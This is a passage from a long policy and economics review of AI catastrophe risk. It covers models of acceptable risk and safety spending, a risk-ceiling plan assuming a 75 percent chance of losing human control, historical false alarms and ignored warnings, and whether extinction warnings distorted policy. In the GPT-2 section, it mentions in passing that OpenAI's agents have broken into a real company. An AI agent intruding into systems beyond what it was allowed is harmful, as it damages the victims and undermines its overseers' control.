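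| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the model, people should spend nothing on safety if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if safety spending is five times less effective than in the baseline. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

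These figures are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. That spending would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth $10 million, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure income in two different units. It uses ten years of GDP to calculate how much safety money can buy, but one year of GDP to value lives. It therefore includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

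Charging for all ten years has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. At Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent, the best choice would then be to spend nothing. Spending would become worthwhile once the risk exceeded about 2.4 percent, and the best amount would be about 8 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones's case for heavy spending therefore holds at the probabilities that many AI researchers give, but not at his baseline. Someone who also valued one future generation should still spend about 5 percent of GDP against a 1 percent risk.

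Lashkari also argues that AI catastrophe is more speculative than Covid was, and that nobody knows quite what spending to prevent it would achieve. Covid was plainly killing people, and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear. He questions the assumed 0.01. For comparison, he estimates that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change, where both the trends and the possible disasters are better understood. He also doubts that safety spending is separate from the speed of AI development, because most proposals for making AI safer would affect how companies develop it. If so, the cost of safety includes giving up some of the growth in Jones's first model.

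### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

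1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

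The package is worth its cost even on these cautious assumptions, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley conclude that people can support much more spending without valuing future generations. They also think governments should avoid arguments that rest on the huge number of future lives, because voters would not accept the costs those arguments could justify.

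The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true figure were below about 0.06, the package would fail the test. Most of the money would be spent on pandemics, and AI safety would get at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, this would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley expect far more risk reduction per dollar than Jones does. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole package. Jones may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since researchers usually do the most promising work first. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial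 spending on AI safety.

None of this is an argument for slowing AI down. A government could fund safety research generously while letting companies develop AI as fast as they liked. Many people who fear overreaction could support this policy, because it would cost money but would not delay any new medicines.

### Adopting slowly while people learn

Jones's planner knows the risk from the start, but real governments learn about it as they go. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). According to Jones's summary, they found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are irreversible.

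Suppose, for example, that a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 30, and a 20 percent chance of doing permanent harm worth 100. Adopting it now is worth 24 − 20 = 4 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 27 but let people find out whether the technology is safe. They would then adopt it only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 27 = 21.6 on average. But if people could undo most of the harm, reducing it to 5, adopting now would be worth 24 − 1 = 23, which is more than waiting.

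The risk of irreversible harm can justify waiting to adopt a technology, even when adopting it now is better than never adopting it. But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and supporters of permissionless innovation doubt that they will. Gradual adoption may be a good compromise, because a few users can reveal a problem before everyone depends on the technology, but it fails if the first mistake can't be undone.

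### Why faster growth could be safer

Jones assumes that people are safe if they don't use the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that halting technological development is dangerous if any risky technology already exists. They distinguish two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from living with a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, and lasts as long as the technology remains dangerous. *Transition risk* comes from developing a new technology.

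Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and reliable protection is 50 years away. The total state risk over that period is about 5 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, protection would arrive in 25 years and the state risk would be about 2.5 percent. If the inventions along the way carried a transition risk of 2 percent at either speed, faster growth would lower the total risk from about 7 percent to about 4.5 percent.

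Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety. Growiec and Prettner give the formula for risk in one version of the model:

yearly risk = m × C^ε × x^β

C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and m, ε and β are positive constants. Risk rises with C, but people can lower it by reducing x. They become more willing to do so as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution do, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. The declining value of extra consumption is also what makes Jones's planner cautious.

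*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a lesson from such models that puts less emphasis on speed. The models suggest that societies should give safety more weight relative to growth as they get richer. Both lessons can be right, because a society can grow quickly while spending more of its income on safety.

Faster growth can also raise the risk. According to a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the transition risk unchanged, but that risk rises if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. In the example above, if haste raised the transition risk from 2 percent to 5 percent, the total at double speed would be 7.5 percent, slightly higher than before. An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also makes an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures".

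Commenters in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggested how such a failure might happen. Even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, so wealth would do little to make them safer. This objection fits AI well, since many people inside the companies say they are racing because others are.

The 2024 result also concerns growth that speeds up every kind of technology equally, including the kinds that protect people. Speeding up only frontier AI is different, because AI systems could become dangerous before researchers knew how to control them. So although the model is a good argument against stopping progress in general, it is a weak one against slowing frontier AI while safety research continues.

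### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a November preprint, applies the same distinction to proposals for slowing frontier AI. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the risk each company may take, for example at 1 percent a month. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most 12 months.

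His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the permitted delay, but it also has to develop the AI in that time.

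Gan's solution is to do the safety research first. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't improve its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research until the 30 months are over. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

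Customers would lose only 13 percent of the five-year value, despite getting no service for the first 30 months, because the supply of computing power grows so fast that most of that value comes near the end. If the full-speed schedule took 36 months instead of 18, they would lose 43 percent. Gan measures the value of services, not lives, so a patient who needed AI during those 30 months would count for little.

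The result also requires safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57 percent, no policy could keep both promises, and between 57 and 69 percent Gan does not know whether one could. Nobody has measured this productivity, so he derives it from a guess by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. If research is as productive as he assumes, a regulator who knew this in advance could choose a cheaper plan that costs customers 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of 8 percent.

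If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would increase the risk, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

A monthly ceiling on risk is also less strict than it sounds. Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the combined risk would be 77 percent, slightly worse than going at full speed. The plan does much better only because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

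Someone who thinks the full-speed risk is 5 percent rather than 75 percent has much less reason to accept the plan. Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so customers would still give up just as much, but would remove at most 5 percentage points of risk. His model also assumes that companies obey the rules, and it represents the rival only as a deadline.

### The assumption that drives each result

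The curvature of the utility function is partly a question of values, so more evidence about AI won't settle it. Most of the other results depend on facts about AI and safety work that people could learn more about, above all how much a given amount of money or time would reduce the danger.

| Model | Main result | Assumption that matters most | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Accept a one-in-three risk | Curvature of 1 and a yearly risk of 1% | With a curvature of 2, accept 4%; with a yearly risk of 2%, accept none |
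| Jones on longer lives | Accept a risk of 25 to 30% | AI halves the death rate, and a safer AI can't come later | If AI doesn't lower the death rate, accept 2 to 7% |
| Jones on spending | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year | The cost of safety, which the model seems to count for one year in ten | If people pay for all ten years, spend nothing against a 1% risk |
| Shulman and Thornley | Spend $400 billion over ten years | The package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points | Below about 0.06 points, it isn't worth the money |
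| Acemoglu and Lensman | Delay adoption | Some harm is irreversible, and people learn while they wait | If people can undo the harm, adopting now may be better |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Faster growth can lower total risk | Standing still is dangerous, and haste adds little danger | If haste makes new technology much riskier, faster growth raises total risk |
| Gan | Cut the risk from 75% to 8% | Safety research is productive enough | Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no policy keeps both promises |

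## What past false alarms and ignored warnings cost

Nobody has measured how much a precaution would reduce the danger from AI, so people on both sides argue by analogy with other technologies. A writer in The Daily Beast says that fear of nuclear power and genetic engineering has made the world more dangerous. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks governments can deal with AI by adapting existing laws. People who fear under-reaction point to asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades after the first warnings.

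False alarms and ignored warnings have both led to deaths. But researchers have had to infer most of the losses, and some of their estimates are much better than others.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. The German government, fearing a similar accident, immediately shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

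*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of closing the reactors. It uses hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and most of the cost came from early deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from 1,100 extra deaths. That implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

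The total cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on the value placed on a life and on how strongly pollution raises death rates. It would be unfair to blame the whole cost on panic after Fukushima, because Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010.

Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. If a major accident cost €500 billion, the closures would be worth their cost only if they prevented one every 60 to 170 years. By 2011, two accidents of the worst class, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 430 years.

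After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which have a little over a quarter of Japan's population, and concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident. Officials have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its hardships, so that conclusion now holds only if death rates rose similarly in the rest of the country. It is also hard to separate the effect of prices from that of the government's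 campaigns to save electricity.

The American case is weaker. The Daily Beast's writer blames half a century of opposition to nuclear power for the loss of carbon-free electricity. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give more weight to finances. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned nuclear plants, and fourteen months later they had delayed 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public opposition and safety rules that raised building costs also contributed, so nobody can divide the blame precisely.

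### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, especially where people eat little besides rice. In 2000 scientists announced Golden Rice, genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Opponents feared that modified crops would harm people's health, spread to other fields or give large companies control over farming. No country let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

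Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. In their model, a government has good reason to wait if approval might do irreversible harm and it expects to learn more. They calculated that, to justify the delay, India's government must have seen approval as costing at least $199 million a year. They take this figure as a measure of the opponents' power, not of any danger that scientists had found.

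If every lost year came from the death of a small child who would otherwise have lived 60 more years, 1.4 million lost years would equal about 23,000 deaths. That is a terrible loss, but even allowing for other crops and countries, it is far below the millions of deaths that the Daily Beast writer blames on overstated fears of biotechnology.

The estimate also assumes that Golden Rice was ready in the early 2000s and that only opposition held it back. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his co-author Dominic Glover dispute this. The first version contained too little beta-carotene. A much better one followed in 2005, but breeders struggled to get good yields from the varieties farmers grow. Supporters answer that the rules on field trials slowed the breeding. Both explanations are probably partly right, in which case opposition caused only part of the loss.

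### Drugs that came too late or too soon

Tegmark wants an FDA for AI. The usual example in favor of such agencies is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects before companies withdrew it. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. Doctors know of only 17 affected American children, whose mothers had mostly taken free samples or pills from abroad.

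In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to 16, with little sign that the drugs companies still introduced were more effective. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drugs would have.

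Critics reply that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because companies had already made the easy discoveries. Peltzman also judged whether drugs worked partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them, and doctors can be wrong about a drug for years.

The usual standard for approving drugs gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculate what that chance should be for each disease to minimize the total harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. They get 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is too strict for the first and too lax for the second. The figures depend on how many of the drugs in trials work, and the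 method doesn't account for companies submitting weaker drugs if approval became easier. Still, the results are a good argument against asking whether a regulator is too cautious in general.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

A British factory inspector warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain limited the dust in some factories from 1931, and by 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The European Union did not agree on a full ban until 1999.

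edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the toll at hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma. One well-known projection, which the epidemiologist Julian Peto and colleagues published in 1999, was about 250,000 deaths among men in western Europe over 35 years. They measured how the death rate had risen with age in each generation and assumed that it would go on rising in the same way. By 2004 other researchers had found that deaths were levelling off sooner than this. The projection also left out lung cancers caused by asbestos, which may be just as numerous.

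The total somewhat overstates the harm from under-reaction, because some people would have died whatever governments did after the first good evidence. A Dutch study came closer to measuring that harm, estimating that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims and saved about €19 billion if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

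Leaded petrol is an even clearer case, because companies had an alternative. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), an alcohol additive worked equally well, and many experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. The maker suspended sales while a government committee examined drivers and garage workers. After some months the committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research. Sales resumed, and for decades almost nobody outside the industry did that research. The pause achieved little because people learned too little during it.

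In the mid-1970s, when leaded petrol use peaked, cars put roughly 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in the United States and another 200,000 in Europe. Children's blood lead fell quickly once countries phased out leaded petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. They combined blood tests with records of petrol use and studies of how lead affects children's IQ. The total depends on how well those studies separate the effects of lead from those of poverty, which also affects test scores. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes.

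### How many alarms were false

These cases don't show which mistake governments make more often. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first report on ignored warnings in 2001, its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner then searched more systematically for such examples. They first published their count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) and described it again in the agency's second report.

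They collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation, most of them from a few books. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then journal articles.

Only four cases met the test:

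- the American campaign to vaccinate everybody against swine flu in 1976
- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize, in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. In the rest, no regulator had acted, the precaution would have created a new risk, or the critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

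Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms among 88 alleged cases shows that lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable. It does not show how often regulations respond to false alarms, because the 88 are cases critics chose to complain about, not a sample of all regulations. Among the cases Hansen and Tickner considered settled, four were false alarms and about 30 were real risks.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria could count non-existent risks as real. For example, they treated some disputed statistical associations as proof of cause, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. A critic on Cambridge Network objects that the definition covers only official action, so it excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism. That scare led many British parents not to vaccinate their children, though health agencies never accepted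 the link.

The larger problem is that a government can overreact to a real danger, which isn't the same as a false alarm. Germany's reactors could have melted down, so closing them can't be a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, however many people the pollution killed. They classed America's halt in nuclear building as a case where critics had defined the risk too narrowly. Slow drug approval wouldn't count as a false alarm either, because some new drugs are dangerous. Most of what worries people who fear overreaction is excessive response to real dangers.

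The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result by counting warnings, whether or not anyone acted on them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, 18 concerned real threats to health and 13 did not. True warnings were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more likely to appear when people weren't already alarmed about other dangers. The amount of media hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

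Mazur's signs give mixed results for the warnings about AI. Many of the warnings come from scientists with relevant expertise, but few began as ordinary research findings, and by September 2026 people were already alarmed. The signs are weak evidence anyway, because they are based on only 31 cases, all about health.

### A pause in genetics

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria living in people's intestines might pick up genes for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics. Biologists complied, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

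The pause lasted about seven months. American officials issued formal rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after experiments suggested the danger was much smaller than biologists had feared. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus almost never infected mice.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the pause did, but it was probably little, since a company had already used the method to make human insulin by 1978. The rules that followed were more of a burden, and a Harvard team had to take its insulin experiments to a military laboratory in England. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been imaginary. But biologists could not have known this in 1974, and they ended the pause before it had done much harm.

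However, the pause didn't stop the Soviet Union from secretly building up a biological weapons programme in those years, and the Asilomar organisers left weapons off the agenda. The case is good evidence that researchers can pause briefly to prevent accidents, but not that a pause can stop a government that wants the dangerous product.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Larger versions followed. In August two recent graduates published a copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model itself in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

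OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, but it called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure that holding the model back was right. GPT-2 now seems very weak, and people often cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. The delay did little harm, since outside researchers waited nine months for a model that few people needed urgently. Meanwhile, other groups tested how convincing readers found its writing and how well software could detect it. Spammers and propagandists did take up later models, so the fear was early but not baseless.

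Still, the publicity was out of proportion to the danger and may have encouraged people to copy the model. Mazur lists lost credibility among the harms of a false alarm, because it makes regulators less able to handle the next risk. Companies can lose credibility too. Someone who remembers GPT-2 has a reason to discount OpenAI's later warnings, even though its agents have since broken into a real company.

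### How AI compares with each case

| Case | Where AI is similar | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A rare accident could be terrible, while the harm from caution is spread thinly over many people | Engineers had decades of operating records, and even the worst accidents were regional |
| Golden Rice | People who need the technology have little say over delay | The rice has one narrow use and cannot pursue a goal |
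| Drug approval | Testing delays some products that would save lives | A drug can't interfere with its own trial, and a regulator can withdraw it |
| Asbestos | Companies collect the profits while others bear much of the harm | The first warnings concerned workers who were already ill |
| Leaded petrol | The companies that sell the product do much of the research on its safety | An equally effective substitute existed |
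| Recombinant DNA | Researchers in the field raised the alarm themselves | The field was small, mostly relied on public money and had less commercial pressure |
| GPT-2 | The same company makes some of today's most powerful models | The fear was that people would misuse a weak model, not that they would lose control of it |

Asbestos and leaded petrol are poor guides to how early people should act on a warning of extinction, because nobody has yet suffered that harm. The swine flu alarm of 1976 is more similar in this respect. Officials were acting on a small outbreak at an army base, one death, and a theory about how flu epidemics start.

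### What the record leaves out

The 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu may have been reasonable, though people usually call it a mistake because the epidemic never came. President Ford had set aside $135 million for vaccines. The campaign vaccinated 40 million Americans, and the vaccine seriously harmed some of them. But the flu epidemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented half of such a loss, the $135 million would have been worth spending as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent. A better criticism is that officials hardly considered making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, as one adviser had suggested. They thought that distributing it would then take too long.

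A warning is even harder to judge when people act on it and the harm never comes. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The people who were spared can't know it, and someone who had forgotten the treaty might well remember the ozone hole as a false alarm.

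The Y2K bug, which edie mentions as a possible false alarm, led companies and governments to spend perhaps $300 billion repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have prevented failures, or most of them may have been unnecessary. Countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that at least some of the spending was wasteful.

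The losses from overreaction are just as easy to miss. About 900,000 people die in Germany each year, so 1,100 extra deaths are roughly one in 800, and no doctor could have identified them. The harm thalidomide did to children was plain to everyone, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a company never developed a drug. A regulator will probably face an inquiry for approving a bad drug but not for delaying a good one. This is a good reason to expect too much caution. Slow harms can be nearly as hard to see, though, and researchers took decades to recognise what lead was doing to children.

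People who compile these lists also choose what to include. The European Environment Agency looked for ignored warnings and found them, while its critics searched for needless rules. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the agency's first report, Maynard points out that we can't know how often regulators get things right.

A list of past false alarms and ignored warnings can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Suppose people have introduced 20 technologies that might have ended humanity. The chance of surviving them all was 12 percent if each carried a 10 percent risk, and 98 percent if each carried a 0.1 percent risk. In both cases, the survivors would find no extinction in their history.

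Some philosophers conclude that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from this clean record. Others think that survival is itself evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad unhurt should suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. On that view, the record favours a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 10 percent by about eight to one. But it barely favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent, since humanity would have had an 82 percent chance of surviving 20 risks of 1 percent each. The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent can decide whether a slowdown is justified. In the earlier example of a slowdown that led to a million deaths, the break-even risk was 0.125 percent, which lies between the two.

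## Whether extinction warnings have distorted AI policy

Germany closed its reactors in response to a danger that was real but that it had overestimated. Some critics of the AI warnings think governments are about to make a similar mistake, while others think the warnings do harm in less obvious ways. Even a correct warning could distort policy in at least four ways:

- **Crowding out:** the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
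- **Capture:** large companies use the fear to win rules that burden smaller rivals and the makers of open models, which anyone can download.
- **Panic:** frightened legislators pass hasty laws.
- **Own goal:** the warnings advertise AI's power and so speed up the race they were meant to slow.

We should see strict laws if legislators panicked, or laws that large companies wanted if those companies captured the process. The people who warned of extinction could have harmed their own cause even if no laws were passed.

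### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though a committee added that nobody could rule catastrophe out. In September 2026 Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that people are discussing existential risk again while giving less priority to current dangers, such as military systems already used to kill people.

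The reasoning is that people and institutions have limited attention, so any attention given to extinction must be taken from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this is true of ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

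The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of AI's capability to do immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12 increase could easily be chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

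One result suggests distraction, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a small rise instead.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. Interviews with early signatories of the 2023 pause letter also support this. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, report that many of the signatories were much more concerned about present problems than about extinction, and that one disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

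Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views just after they read five short items, which is very different from years of news coverage. Their main questions also let people rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament that spends a day on one bill can't spend it on another. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, says the effect on institutions, including their funding and regulatory attention, is still an open question.

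A later study suggests that extinction had not taken up much of the public's attention anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI. It also says that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. The study predates Coxon's resignation by ten months, so this may no longer be true.

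The legislative record also counts against crowding out. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's main bill on catastrophic risk, but within about a month he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. After two years of extinction warnings, legislators still passed laws about present harms, and found them easier to pass than laws about catastrophic risk.

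There is better evidence of crowding out in specialised bodies. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when fear of frontier AI was at the top of the agenda. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so some present harms lost their place in an important institution. But the government also gave the institute more work on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, so extinction can't have been its only concern.

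### Baptists, bootleggers and motives

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compares the demand for AI regulation to support for the ban on alcohol in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the case of AI, his Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and his bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive.

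His example is American banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to stop banks from being "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger. This is suggestive, but the banks might have grown as much or more without the act.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in technology start-ups. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* extends the accusation to consumer and advocacy groups, saying their work often helps entrench established companies. Andreessen himself is suspicious of people paid to study the dangers of AI. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links meant to support this suspicion and found Stanford researchers who had studied AI's benefits as well as its risks.

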